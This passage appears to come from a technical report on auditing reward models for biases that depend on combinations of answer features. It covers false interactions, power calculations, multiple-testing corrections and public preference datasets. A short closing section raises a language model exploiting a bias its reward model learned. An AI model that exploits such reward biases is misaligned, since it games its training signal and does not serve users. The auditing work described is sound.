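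Later that year, Wood, Tuke and colleagues (2014), in *Another explanation for apparent epistasis*, looked for the same pairs in 450 people with fully sequenced genomes. They also replicated many of the interactions, but in each case a single third variant explained the whole effect. That variant was not among the roughly 530,000 that Hemani's team had measured in each person.

Hemani and his co-authors replied that this could not explain pairs in which one variant was far from the gene, but they kept investigating. According to Retraction Watch's *Authors — except one — retract 2014 Nature paper on genetics* (2021), they submitted a first warning about their statistical test in October 2015 and worked on the problem until 2020, using simulations that required hundreds of billions of tests. Hemani, Shakhbazov and colleagues (2021) report in *Retraction Note* that the test can give too many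 false positives when a variant near the gene has a large effect of its own and the measured variants track it imperfectly. They retracted the paper on 11 August 2021. All 14 authors accepted the new interpretation, but one, Greg Gibson, opposed the retraction because he thought it would discourage scientists from correcting their own work.

Geneticists now call this error phantom epistasis. It doesn't explain every reported interaction. In *Genetic interactions affecting human gene expression identified by variance association mapping*, 57 of 131 replicated interactions remained significant after the researchers accounted for the effects of single variants in full sequence data.

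Replication didn't expose the error because the new groups of people had the same correlations between variants. Similarly, testing on held-out preference pairs from the same dataset can rule out interactions that arose by chance, but not those that are proxies for an unmeasured feature.

### Two stand-ins for one unmeasured feature

Suppose a reward model adds one point to the score of a thorough answer and adds nothing for length or lists. A fifth of all answers are thorough. The auditor has no measure of thoroughness, but records whether each answer is long and whether it has many lists. Each of these features agrees with thoroughness 80% of the time, and their errors are independent.

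| Kind of answer | Share of all answers | Share that are thorough | Average points for thoroughness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long, many lists | 16% | 80% | 0.80 |
| Long, few lists | 16% | 20% | 0.20 |
| Short, many lists | 16% | 20% | 0.20 |
| Short, few lists | 52% | 1.5% | 0.015 |

The difference of differences is $0.80-0.20-0.20+0.015\approx0.42$, so the auditor would report that the reward model favours the combination of length and lists. Thoroughness is rare, so either feature alone is weak evidence of it, but both together are strong evidence. The product of the two features therefore helps predict thoroughness in a way that their sum can't. If half of all answers were thorough, the four shares would be 94%, 50%, 50% and 6%, and the false interaction would disappear.

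de los Campos, Sorensen and Toro (2019), in *Imperfect Linkage Disequilibrium Generates Phantom Epistasis (& Perils of Big Data)*, worked out the general conditions for two markers and an unmeasured variant. All three must be correlated with one another, and the sum of the markers' separate effects must capture the variant only imperfectly. In simulations with real human genomes, they gave one variant an effect that explained 1% of a trait, with no interactions at all. A test that should have raised a false alarm 5% of the time did so up to 28% of the time.

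This worst case occurred with 250,000 people and markers that were only weakly correlated ($R^2$ of about 0.1). Larger samples made the problem worse because they make any nonzero coefficient easier to detect, including a misleading one. Likewise, in the thoroughness example, if the rest of the score has a standard deviation of 2, an audit of 1,000 answers would have about a 30% chance of finding the false interaction, and an audit of 10,000 would be almost certain to find it.

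De los Campos and colleagues found no excess of false alarms when the two markers were on different chromosomes, but the features of answers have no equivalent separation.

An auditor can check for a false interaction by measuring thoroughness and adding it to the regression, but this works fully only if the measure is accurate. With a rater who judges thoroughness correctly 90% of the time, the false interaction would shrink from 0.42 to 0.26. A second, independent rating solves this problem, because disagreements between the raters show how unreliable each one is. Using the second rating as an instrument for the first, a standard remedy for measurement error, would remove the false interaction completely in this example.

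Even if nobody has measured the suspected feature, one can estimate how large its effect would have to be to produce the interaction. Ignatieva and Ferreira (2025) did this in *Phantom epistasis through the lens of genealogies* for 12 pairs of nearby variants from the retracted study. They couldn't rule out phantom epistasis, because an unmeasured variant with an effect of about 0.1 standard deviations could have produced each interaction. In a reward model whose scores vary by two points, an interaction is probably real if an unmeasured quality of answers would have to change the score by ten points to produce it.

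Controlled rewrites are the strongest check, because thoroughness cancels if all four versions of an answer are equally thorough.

### Effects that add on one scale but not on another

An interaction can also come from the choice of units. Suppose that a confident tone adds 3 points to the score and a citation adds 1, whatever the tone. The scores contain no interaction. But let each answer compete with an opponent that scores the same as the hesitant version without a citation, and convert the scores into chances of winning:

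| | No citation | Citation | Effect of a citation |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Hesitant** | 50% | 73% | +23 points |
| **Confident** | 95% | 98% | +3 points |

Citations seem to help hesitant answers far more than confident ones, but only because win rates can't exceed 100%. An answer that already wins 95% of the time can't gain another 23 percentage points. Human ratings from 1 to 100 also have a ceiling, so they can produce the same effect.

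An interaction can even reverse direction when the scale changes. Rohrer and Arslan (2021) simulated a mentoring programme that reduced the chance of quitting from 4.5% to 1.1% among remote workers and from 46.0% to 32.1% among on-site workers. The programme helped on-site workers about four times as much in percentage points, but it helped remote workers more than twice as much on the logit scale.

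Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*, warned psychologists that some interactions depend on the scale used to measure the outcome. Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011), in *On the interpretation of removable interactions*, discussed the distinction between these removable interactions and nonremovable ones. An interaction is removable if some order-preserving transformation of the outcome makes the effects add up. *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) gives a simple simulated example in which a significant interaction disappears when the outcome is replaced by its logarithm. If one feature reverses the direction of another's effect, the interaction is nonremovable, because an order-preserving transformation can't undo the reversal.

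For a score of $\mu+\alpha a+\beta b+\gamma ab$, the effect of $b$ is $2(\beta+\gamma)$ when $a=1$ and $2(\beta-\gamma)$ when $a=-1$. The two effects have opposite signs only if $|\gamma|>|\beta|$. Likewise, the effect of $a$ changes sign with $b$ only if $|\gamma|>|\alpha|$, so an interaction smaller than both main effects is always removable. *Buy three but get only two* claims more broadly that the smallest of the three effects in such a design is never interpretable. In a pure interaction of two features, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are zero, so both effects reverse. Scale can therefore explain many interactions that strengthen or weaken an effect, but not a pure one like $0.4ab$.

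In the PRISM ratings, length raised ratings more on controversial topics than on others. This could be a ceiling effect if answers on other topics already had high ratings. The interaction between cautionary phrases and prompt length is harder to explain this way, because the estimated effect changes sign.

For a reward model, the raw score is the best default scale for testing interactions. Under the Bradley-Terry model, score differences are on the logit scale and don't depend on the opposing response, whereas differences in win rate depend on it. Reinforcement learning also uses the scores directly. If a developer compresses high scores before training, the auditor should test the compressed scores, because those are the rewards the language model will receive. Best-of-N sampling depends only on the order of the scores, so an interaction that disappears under a single order-preserving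 rescaling of all the scores doesn't affect which response is chosen.

For human data, using a regression that suits the outcome helps avoid false interactions. Domingue (2022) warns that a mismatch tends to produce them. Logistic regression is the natural choice for preference labels. For bounded ratings, Rohrer and Arslan recommend models that treat the top rating as "this high or higher".

Logistic regression can still show false interactions when some labels are noisier than others. If labelers guess more often on technical prompts, every feature will seem to matter less there and so will appear to interact with prompt type. When all the effects shrink by a similar proportion, noisier labels are a more likely cause than many separate interactions.

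### Curved effects mistaken for interactions

A reward model may prefer answers of medium length. Let $x$ be length and $z$ the number of headings, both measured in standard deviations from the average, and suppose the model subtracts $0.3x^2$ from the score and ignores headings. Longer answers have more headings, with a correlation $\rho$ of 0.5. If both features follow a normal distribution, a regression on $x$, $z$ and $xz$ gives main effects of zero and an interaction of

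$$-0.3\times\frac{2\rho}{1+\rho^2}=-0.24.$$

The auditor would conclude that headings help short answers and hurt long ones. This false result looks exactly like a pure interaction, with effects that reverse direction, so the rule about scale would not catch it. It arises because $z$ tends to be high when $x$ is high, so $xz$ resembles the missing $x^2$.

Data Colada, a blog about research methods, uses a similar example to criticise a popular check that sorts the data into low, medium and high values of one feature and fits a straight line for the other feature in each group. Curvature within the groups still distorts the result. In several of 300 simulated scenarios with curved effects and no interaction, the method's false-positive rate exceeded 70%. *Interacting With Curves* reports that the rate for the ordinary regression can reach 100% in realistic situations.

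Allowing each main effect to be nonlinear fixes this. In this example, adding $x^2$ to the regression is enough, which for preference pairs means adding $x_1^2-x_2^2$. When the shape is unknown, a generalised additive model can estimate a smooth curve for each feature. The auditor then tests whether adding the interaction improves the fit over those curves alone.

*A Response to Recent Critiques of Hainmueller, Mummolo and Xu (2019)* (2025) defends the method and objects that the critics never defined what they wanted to estimate. Serrano-Serrat (2026), in *Quantities of Interest for Interactions*, shows that the two sides are answering different questions. Suppose that answers to technical prompts average one standard deviation above the mean length and answers to casual prompts average one standard deviation below it. With the $-0.3x^2$ reward, making every answer slightly longer changes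 the average score at a rate of −0.6 per standard deviation for technical prompts and +0.6 for casual ones. But at any given length, the effect of making an answer longer is the same for both types of prompt.

The first comparison is useful to a developer who expects all answers to get longer, but an auditor needs the second to find out whether the reward model applies a different standard to technical prompts.

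Fitting a straight-line model may answer neither question. In one of Serrano-Serrat's simulations, the correct answer to both was −0.5, but the straight-line model's average estimate was positive. Estimates from flexible curves were correct on average. But choosing a curve's shape and testing the interaction on the same data makes the result look more certain than it is. Serrano-Serrat therefore suggests choosing the shape on one half of the data, testing on the other half, then swapping the halves and combining the results.

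### Rewrites that change other features

Controlled rewrites avoid most of these problems, but even a perfectly consistent rewriter can create a false interaction if its side effects don't cancel in the four-version contrast.

Suppose that making an answer confident always removes 50 words and adding a citation always adds 50. The original hesitant answer has 300 words, the length the reward model scores highest. The model subtracts 0.2 from any version 50 words longer or shorter. Tone and citations affect the score only by changing the length.

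| Version | Words | Effect of length on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Hesitant, no citation | 300 | 0 |
| Confident, no citation | 250 | −0.2 |
| Hesitant, citation | 350 | −0.2 |
| Confident, citation | 300 | 0 |

The contrast is $0-(-0.2)-(-0.2)+0=0.4$. Repeating the experiment on new answers of similar length would give the same false result, and so would using a second rewriter with the same habits.

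To expose the problem, the auditor can draw a target length for each version at random and have the rewriter meet it. Length then no longer depends on tone or citations, so its curved effect adds noise to the individual contrasts but cancels in the average. A simpler test is to change only the length of the original answer. If adding or removing 50 words lowers the score by 0.2, the auditor knows how much of the contrast could be due to length.

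### When a real interaction is a bias

An interaction that survives these checks may still reflect good judgement. For example, people want jargon in some answers and plain words in others. An interaction is legitimate if careful people share the preference behind it, and biased otherwise. The same pattern can be legitimate in the preference data and a bias in the reward model trained on it.

Suppose the scores in the thoroughness example come from human labelers. They reasonably reward thorough answers, and the link between length and lists in their choices is a side effect. Length and lists might be easier for a reward model trained on those choices to detect than thoroughness. Rewarding the combination would lower the model's training loss, so it could learn a real preference for long answers with many lists, including padded ones. Scoring four equally thorough versions of an answer (short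 or long, with few or many lists) would reveal this preference, which careful judges would not share.

To decide how much of an interaction is legitimate, an auditor should have people compare the same versions that the reward model scored, separately in each context. For example, the $0.4ab$ reward model gives the version with a citation a 69% chance of winning among confident answers and a 31% chance among hesitant ones. Suppose careful judges prefer the citation in 70% of confident pairs and 60% of hesitant pairs. The model is then about right on confident answers but wrong on hesitant ones. On the logit scale, the citation's effect differs between the two contexts by about 0.44 for the judges and 1.6 for the model, so just over a quarter of the model's interaction is legitimate.

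Pooling the verdicts would hide this. The judges would favour citations in 65% of all pairs and the model would favour them in 50%, so the model would seem to undervalue citations in general. Raising the value of every citation would then make the model worse on confident answers.

The size of the excess is less certain than its direction, because a reward model's scores may be stretched or compressed relative to human preferences. The evidence of bias is clearest when the model gives a higher score to one version and the judges prefer the other. For example, the triple spaces in answers about politics raised the score, but the judge almost never preferred them.

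That judge was a language model, which may share the reward model's biases. Auditors should therefore compare a model judge with people in every combination of features. For example, if pairs are split equally among four combinations, a judge can agree with people on 90% of pairs overall but disagree on 40% of those in one combination, which may be the one where the reward model is biased.

Human judges may also reproduce the bias under investigation if they judge as quickly as the original labelers did. They should have time to check whether a cited source exists and supports the claim, and they shouldn't know which features the auditor has changed.

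## How much data detection needs

The $0.4ab$ bias is large. If labelers had it and all four kinds of answer were equally common, a planned test would have an 80% chance of detecting it with about 115 random preference pairs. Smaller biases, wider searches and rarer features can raise the number of pairs needed to hundreds of thousands.

### The 4-times and 16-times rules

According to a popular rule, detecting an interaction takes 4 times the sample of a main effect of the same size, and 16 times the sample if the interaction is half as large. The statistician Andrew Gelman derived it from a simple experiment. In the version that Gelman (2018) gives in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction*, half of $N$ people receive a treatment, and half of each group are women. Outcomes vary within each group with a standard deviation of $\sigma$. The main effect is the difference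 between two averages of $N/2$ people each, so its standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2}{N/2}+\frac{\sigma^2}{N/2}}=\frac{2\sigma}{\sqrt N}.$$

The interaction is a difference of differences between four averages of $N/4$ people each, with a standard error of

$$\sqrt{4\times\frac{\sigma^2}{N/4}}=\frac{4\sigma}{\sqrt N}.$$

Standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, so halving the interaction's standard error to match the main effect's takes 4 times as many people. If the interaction is also half the size of the main effect, its standard error has to be halved again, for a total of 16 times as many. A study with 80% power for the main effect has only 10% power for such an interaction.

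The rule depends on what "half the size" means. Gelman (2023), in a follow-up with the same title, works through the first three cases below. The last row adds a pure interaction.

| Effect in group 1 | Effect in group 2 | Main effect | Interaction | Sample for the interaction, relative to the main effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 25 | 20 | 10 | 16 times |
| 10 | 30 | 20 | 20 | 4 times |
| 0 | 40 | 20 | 40 | The same |
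| −20 | 20 | 0 | 40 | No sample would find the main effect |

Gelman treats the first row as typical of psychology and medicine, where researchers usually start from an effect they expect to hold for everyone. The first row is a poor default for a reward model whose developer has already corrected the average effects.

The comparison between main effects and interactions also depends on how the features are coded. With features coded −1 and +1, the main effect is $2\alpha$ and the difference of differences is $4\gamma$, so both coefficients have the same standard error, $\sigma/\sqrt N$. Equal coefficients therefore need equal samples, as *is the power to test an interaction effect* (2019) also points out. *Interaction analyses* (2019) measures effects as correlations and finds that an interaction half the size of the main effect needs 4 times the sample, and one a quarter of the size needs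 16 times. These sources use different units but agree on the statistics.

The number of participants needed to detect an interaction depends on how the second feature changes a known effect. Suppose that an experiment with 100 participants has just enough power to show that people prefer citations in confident answers, and a researcher then adds hesitant answers. If hesitancy removes the preference completely, the new experiment needs about 400 participants. If it removes only 70% of the preference, the experiment needs 800, according to Data Colada. If hesitancy *reverses* the preference, the same calculation gives only 100. *How Many Participants Do I Need to Test an Interaction?* likewise classifies interactions by whether the second factor reverses, removes or weakens the effect. When researchers test for it, a pure interaction, where the effect reverses, needs the fewest participants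 to detect for a given effect within one tone.

### Sample sizes for preference pairs

Preference labels are yes-or-no outcomes, so the calculation looks a little different. In the regression on pairs, the predictor for the interaction is $D=a_1b_1-a_2b_2$. A pair in which the first answer wins with probability $p$ adds $p(1-p)D^2$ to the information about $\gamma$. When the answers are evenly matched, $p(1-p)$ is ¼, so $N$ pairs give a standard error of about $1/\sqrt{N\,\mathrm{Var}(D)/4}$. To have the desired power, the true effect must be $z_{\text{sig}}+z_{\text{power}}$ standard errors from zero, which gives

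$$N\approx\frac{(z_{\text{sig}}+z_{\text{power}})^2}{\gamma^2\times\tfrac14\mathrm{Var}(D)}.$$

For a two-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power, the two $z$ values are 1.96 and 0.84. If the features are balanced and independent, $ab$ has a variance of 1 in each answer and $D$ has a variance of 2. An effect of 0.05 per unit of $ab$ then needs

$$N\approx\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2}{0.05^2\times 0.5}\approx 6{,}300.$$

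This is a subtle bias. When the two answers differ in $ab$, the favoured one wins 52.5% of the time.

That figure assumes one test, planned in advance. An auditor who tries many combinations has to demand stronger evidence from each. The simplest way is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% level by the number of tests and so keeps the chance of even one false positive below 5%. With 100 balanced features and the same effect of 0.05, the formula gives:

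| Search | Tests | Required p-value | Preference pairs needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One planned test | 1 | 0.05 | 6,300 |
| All single features | 100 | 0.0005 | 15,000 |
| All pairs | 4,950 | 0.00001 | 22,000 |
| All triples | 161,700 | 0.0000003 | 28,000 |
| All sets of four | 3.9 million | 0.00000001 | 34,000 |

Going from 100 tests to 161,700 less than doubles the sample needed, because the required $z$ value grows very slowly with the number of tests. An auditor with 15,000 pairs, enough to test 100 single features, would need about 50% more data to test every combination of two features.

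A single test can also cover both features and their product. Verhoeven, Casella and McIntyre (2010), in *Epistasis*, argue that when genes interact, joint tests of two variants can detect them more often than tests of single variants, despite the heavier correction for multiple testing. For a pure interaction, the two main-effect terms contribute nothing and raise the sample needed for one planned test from 6,300 to about 8,700. The joint test helps when the features also have main effects, though it doesn't show which of the three terms is responsible.

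### Rare combinations

The rarity of a feature combination increases the data needed far more than the number of tests does. If two independent features each occur in 5% of answers, only 0.25% of answers have both. If having both adds 0.5 to the reward, beyond any separate effects, such an answer has a 62% chance of beating an otherwise equal one.

The regression can use only the part of the product that the single features don't explain. For independent features with frequency $q$, that part has a variance of $[q(1-q)]^2$ in each answer, or $0.0475^2\approx0.0023$ here. The difference between two answers has twice that variance, so

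$$N\approx\frac{7.85}{0.5^2\times\tfrac14\times 0.0045}\approx 28{,}000,$$

without any correction for multiple tests. Only about 140 of those 28,000 pairs contain an answer with both features.

| Frequency of each feature | Answers with both | Pairs needed for a joint effect of 0.5, one planned test |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 1,000 |
| 20% | 4% | 2,500 |
| 10% | 1% | 7,800 |
| 5% | 0.25% | 28,000 |
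| 2% | 0.04% | 163,000 |
| 1% | 0.01% | 640,000 |

For features at 5%, searching all 4,950 pairs raises the requirement to about 98,000, and a single planned test of three such features combined requires about 590,000. Verhoeven and colleagues found the same limit in simulations. When the rarer version of each gene variant had a frequency of 1–10%, their search hardly ever identified both variants correctly, even with 1,000 people.

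Based on the first row of the table, a researcher can reduce the number of labels needed from 28,000 to about 1,000 by commissioning equal numbers of all four kinds of answer.

### Correlated features, noisy labels and repeated raters

The calculations so far assume independent features. If tone and citations are each balanced but have a correlation of 0.8, 90% of answers are either confident with a citation or hesitant without one. The product $ab$ is +1 for those answers, so its variance falls from 1 to $1-0.8^2=0.36$, and the number of pairs needed rises from 6,300 to about 17,000. Two answers to one prompt also often share a format because the prompt called for it. If their $ab$ values have a correlation of 0.5, the number of pairs needed doubles.

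Formatting features are correlated in real data. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, analysed 137,113 votes from Compar:IA, a website backed by the French government on which people compare answers from two anonymous language models. The estimated effects of headers and of lists each fell by about 60% when the regression also included the other formatting features. Zilinskas and colleagues conclude that the data can't cleanly separate the effects of features that usually appear together.

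Random labeling errors weaken every apparent effect. If labelers pick the wrong answer by accident 10% of the time, the apparent effect shrinks to 0.8 times its true size, and detecting it takes a sample $1/0.8^2\approx1.6$ times as large. The labelers for InstructGPT agreed on 72.6% of comparisons. If accidents caused all of that disagreement, the error rate would be about 16% and the sample would have to be 2.2 times as large. That is an upper limit, because people also disagree for genuine reasons, which the Bradley-Terry model already allows for. For comparison, three annotators in *Verifiable Visual Rewards Transfer from Synthetic Scenes to Natural Prompts* (2026) agreed on 83.8% of image pairs when none of them declared a tie.

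Errors in measuring the *features* reduce the power to detect interactions more than main effects, because the errors compound when features are multiplied. Suppose a language model classifies tone and citations with 90% accuracy each. Each measured feature then has a correlation of 0.8 with the true one, so the measured product has a correlation of only 0.64 with the true product. The required sample grows by a factor of 1.6 for a single feature, 2.4 for a pair and 3.8 for a triple.

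Repeated labels on one pair also give less information than the same number of labels on separate pairs. *ResponseRank* (2025) uses MultiPref, a dataset with four labels for each of 10,461 pairs. If labels agree as often as they did for InstructGPT, four labels on one pair give about as much information as 1.7 labels on separate pairs. An auditor with a fixed budget should usually buy single labels for more pairs.

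People differ in their tastes as well. Let $\gamma$ vary from one labeler to another with a standard deviation of $\tau$, and let $G$ labelers judge equal numbers of pairs. With balanced features, the variance of the estimate is about

$$\frac{2}{N}+\frac{\tau^2}{G}.$$

Adding pairs shrinks only the first term. Detecting an average effect of 0.05 requires a total variance of at most about 0.00032. If $\tau$ is 0.1, the second term alone exceeds that with fewer than 32 labelers, so no number of pairs would be enough. With MultiPref's 227 annotators, 7,300 pairs would suffice. *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has a better design for this because it uses more labelers, with 18,891 comparisons from 1,819 participants, or about ten each.

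The most cautious approach is to count each person as one observation. *After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (2026) does this in its power analysis, treating 34 participants who each made several choices as 34 observations. Standard errors clustered by labeler waste less data, but they require a dataset that identifies the labelers, and Compar:IA's public release doesn't.

### What public datasets can detect

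*Pref-CTRL* (2026) describes SHP, which has 385,800 pairs of Reddit comments with the higher-rated comment as the winner. That is more than twice as many pairs as HH-RLHF has. Newer human datasets can be much smaller, such as the 6,390 comparisons of websites built by AI agents that *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (2026) released. The table gives the smallest interaction, measured as a difference of differences, that a search of all pairs of 100 features would find with 80% power. It assumes independent features, one label per comparison, no ties and no extra noise, so the smallest detectable interaction is larger in practice.

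| Dataset | Comparisons | Each feature in 50% of answers | Each feature in 5% of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 385,800 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| HH-RLHF (training pairs) | 160,800 | 0.07 | 0.39 |
| Compar:IA (French votes with a winner) | 137,293 | 0.08 | 0.42 |
| MultiPref | 10,461 | 0.29 | More than 1.5 |
| Arena Webdev Preferences | 6,390 | 0.37 | More than 1.9 |

The $0.4ab$ bias has a difference of differences of 1.6. Any of these datasets could reveal a bias that large between common features, but the two small ones would be unreliable if both features were rare. MultiPref also has fewer usable comparisons than its size suggests, because 26% of its labels are ties. After *ResponseRank* removed long texts and ties and kept one label per pair, about 7,300 comparisons remained.

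Developers often pool datasets. *RightDiff* (2026) combines public sources into about 109,000 pairs covering conversation, mathematics and code. Pooling helps detect an interaction that is the same in every domain, but one that occurs only in code can be detected only from the code pairs. Larger datasets exist, but they may not measure what an auditor wants. GPT-4 labeled the 340,025 UltraFeedback samples in the training mixture of *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (2025), so a search of them would find GPT-4's preferences. HPDv3 has 1.17 million comparisons, according to *PosterReward* (2026), but they are of images.

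### Querying the reward model instead

A reward model gives the same text the same score each time, so the four-version contrast for one answer has no label noise. Uncertainty remains only because the contrast varies between answers and because rewriting is imperfect. If the contrasts have a mean of $c$ and a standard deviation of $s$, the number of answers needed is about

$$N\approx\frac{(z_{\text{sig}}+z_{\text{power}})^2s^2}{c^2}.$$

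An effect of 0.05 per unit of $ab$ corresponds to a contrast of 0.2. If the contrast has a standard deviation of 2 across answers, a planned test needs about 800 answers in four versions each, or roughly 3,100 scores. A contrast of 1.6, as in the $0.4ab$ example, needs only about 15 answers. The 2,400 rewrites for the 800-answer test would cost about $3 at the price Reber and colleagues paid for rewriting film reviews, though longer answers would cost more.

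When the auditor rewrites answers to create a combination of features, the combination's natural rarity hardly matters, because one that occurs in 0.25% of natural answers is as easy to create as a common one. The limit is the supply of varied prompts, since a thousand rewrites of answers to ten prompts show only how the reward model behaves on those ten.

Zang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Auditor*, turned this kind of audit into a formal test. They altered benchmark data in ten ways, five of which change the prompt (by adding typos or a random web link, for instance) and five the answers (by swapping synonyms or translating them, for instance). For each preference pair $i$, they compute the reward model's confidence in the correct answer, $\sigma(r_{\text{chosen}}-r_{\text{rejected}})$, before and after the alteration. The loss of confidence is $\Delta_i$. The test then works as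 follows:

1. Compute the average of the $\Delta_i$ divided by its standard error.
2. Flip the sign of each $\Delta_i$ at random and compute the statistic again. If the alteration makes no systematic difference, "before" and "after" are interchangeable, so flipped data should look much like the real data.
3. Repeat this $B$ times, and count the number of times $c$ that the flipped statistic is at least as large as the real one.
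4. Report the p-value $(c+1)/(B+1)$ and an effect size, the average of the $\Delta_i$ divided by their standard deviation.

Comparing each pair with its own altered version adds a lot of power. If the two confidences have a correlation of 0.9, the paired test needs about a tenth as much data as a comparison of two unrelated groups. The random flips avoid the assumption that confidence changes are normally distributed, which they often weren't. Adding 1 to both counts prevents a p-value of zero, but 999 flips can then never give a p-value below 0.001. A Bonferroni search of 4,950 pairs would need about 99,000 flips for each test.

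Zang and colleagues tested 26 reward models. On chat prompts, confidence fell significantly in 22 of them under at least one alteration of the answers, and in 15 of those 22 it also fell significantly under at least one alteration of the prompt. Synonyms and translation were the most harmful alterations. However, these tests measure main effects, so opposite changes in different pairs can cancel out.

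Their results nevertheless contain a possible interaction, because they tested translation and detailed Markdown formatting both separately and together. For the model Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B, the effect sizes on chat prompts were 0.74 for translation, −0.11 for Markdown and 0.05 for both together. If the effects were additive, the combined effect would be about 0.6. This is only a hint of an interaction, because each effect size is in units of a different standard deviation and a language model wrote the versions separately. But the original and the three altered versions are the four needed to measure an interaction, so anyone with the scores could compute $r_{11}-r_{10}-r_{01}+r_{00}$ for each answer and apply the same sign-flipping test to the result.

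### Controlling the false discovery rate

Bonferroni is strict because it limits the chance of even one false positive. An auditor who plans to follow up every lead may prefer to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the reported findings. The usual method is the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure. The auditor sorts the $L$ p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$-th p-value is at most $0.05k/L$, and reports the first $k$ findings. The threshold becomes more lenient as the number of real effects grows.

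If 50 of 4,950 feature pairs interact, each with a coefficient of 0.05, finding 80% of them takes about 15,000 preference pairs with Benjamini-Hochberg and 22,000 with Bonferroni. Benjamini-Hochberg would report about 42 interactions, two of them false. If only one pair interacts, Benjamini-Hochberg has almost no advantage. The gain can also be small with fewer tests. *PAWS* (2026), a study of robot learning from human preferences, made 24 comparisons. On one task, its new method beat five of six competing methods after Bonferroni correction and all six after Benjamini-Hochberg.

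Reward Auditor uses a group-aware version, which estimates the probability $w_i$ that there is no effect for test $i$ to detect and relaxes that test's threshold to $0.05k/(Lw_i)$. If altering answers causes real damage more often than altering prompts, tests of answer alterations get more lenient thresholds. An auditor could group feature pairs similarly, for example by whether queries to a reward model had already flagged them. The benefit is modest, since doubling the threshold in the example above would reduce the required 15,000 pairs only to about 14,000.

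Zang and colleagues prove an upper bound on the false discovery rate that allows for correlated tests, but the bound exceeds the nominal rate by at least $\sqrt{\ln L/(2L)}$, where $L$ is the number of tests. For 260 tests (26 models and ten alterations) and a nominal rate of 5%, the bound is at least 15%, though the actual rate may be much lower.

All these corrections assume the auditor can count the tests. That is impossible if someone has browsed the data, tried several definitions of "confident" and kept the best. Sample splitting solves this by letting the auditor search one half of the data in any way, then test a short list of candidate biases on the other half. The halves shouldn't share prompts or, ideally, labelers.

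Splitting the data reduces power. Suppose an auditor has 23,900 preference pairs and the true effect is 0.05. If they pick the 20 most promising of 4,950 feature pairs in one half of the data and test them in the other with a Bonferroni correction for 20 tests, they find the true interaction about 67% of the time, compared with 85% for a single search of all the data. An auditor with a reward model doesn't need to split the data, because they can confirm a finding on new prompts.

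### Why significant estimates are too large

When power is low, an estimate reaches significance only if chance has exaggerated it. In Gelman's example with 10% power, the significant estimates were on average more than three times the true effect.

The same happens with preference pairs. Suppose the true coefficient is 0.05 and a researcher has 1,000 pairs. The standard error is 0.045, so the test has 20% power, and no positive estimate below 0.088 can be significant. The estimates that are significant in the right direction average 0.11, more than twice the true value. *Interaction analyses* therefore warns against planning a replication around a published estimate from a small sample. A researcher who relied on the 0.11 estimate would collect about 1,200 new pairs and have only a 24% chance of confirming the effect.

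Searching many combinations exaggerates effects in the same way, even when the dataset would be large enough for one planned test. With 6,300 pairs and a Bonferroni correction for 4,950 tests, the chance of finding the 0.05 effect is 5%, and any significant estimate will be at least 0.079. Estimating the effect again on new data removes the exaggeration.

Collecting labels until a result becomes significant causes a similar problem, because each extra check is another chance of a false positive. For conjoint experiments, Molitor and colleagues propose a "confidence sequence", an interval that stays valid however often researchers check it. It is wider than an ordinary confidence interval at any sample size, but researchers can stop early when the effect is clear. In the paper's tests, stopping early often saved more than 25% of the planned sample on average.

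### What a null result means

An interaction may still exist when the result isn't significant, and the confidence interval shows how large an interaction the data still allow. With 6,300 pairs and an estimate of exactly zero, the 95% interval runs from −0.035 to 0.035. The auditor can conclude that any average interaction between these two features is probably smaller than 0.035 in either direction, for answers and labelers like the ones in the data.

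To show that any interaction is too small to matter, the auditor chooses in advance the smallest interaction that would matter and checks whether the confidence interval excludes it. If that threshold is 0.05 and the true interaction is zero, the auditor needs about 6,900 pairs for an 80% chance of excluding it with a 90% interval, the usual choice for such tests. Molitor and colleagues similarly suggest stopping data collection when the interval is narrow enough, whether or not it includes zero.

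A search that finds nothing doesn't rule out interactions. If ten feature pairs each had an interaction of 0.05, a Bonferroni-corrected search of 4,950 pairs in a dataset of 6,300 comparisons would have a 58% chance of missing all ten.

Even a very large sample doesn't help if the test measures the wrong quantity. Zilinskas and colleagues tested ten interactions between formatting features in their 137,113 votes, and none remained significant after the Benjamini-Hochberg correction. But they used products of differences, such as the difference in bold text times the difference in headers, which can't represent a preference for a combination within an answer. The null result therefore leaves open whether people like bold text more in answers with headers.

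The same study shows how little a null main effect can mean. Code blocks had no detectable effect on votes overall, with a one standard deviation increase changing the odds of winning by +0.8% (95% interval −0.8% to +4.5%). But the estimate was +13.1% among coding prompts and −6.1% among writing prompts. The exact figures are tentative because the researchers sorted prompts with unvalidated keyword rules and did not correct these estimates for multiple tests. The pattern is still plausible, and probably reflects good judgement by the voters. Likewise, the near-zero correlations that Oprea and Bâra found for sentiment and politeness in HH-RLHF don't limit how strongly either feature might interact with others.

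Null results from a reward model can be much more informative, because the auditor sees the contrast for every answer, not just the average. Suppose an auditor tests 200 randomly chosen prompts with clean rewrites, and every contrast between tone and citations is smaller than 0.1 in either direction. Then, with 95% confidence, at most about 1.5% of prompts from the same source have a contrast of 0.1 or more. This limit does not apply to other features or other kinds of prompt.

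## Evidence from training runs

A bias that depends on a combination of features does harm only if the reward model learns it and a language model trained on the reward model's scores then exploits it. Theory and experiments show fairly clearly how each step happens with artificial features, but there is much less evidence on real reward models.

### How networks learn products of features

Learning a pure interaction lowers a reward model's training loss as much as learning a main effect of the same size. Suppose labelers have the $0.4ab$ bias and nothing else predicts their choices. Learning the bias lowers the average loss from 0.693 to 0.656. If labelers had a $0.4a$ bias instead, learning it would lower the loss by the same amount. But gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment of weights that trains neural networks, may take much longer to learn a product of features than a single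 feature.

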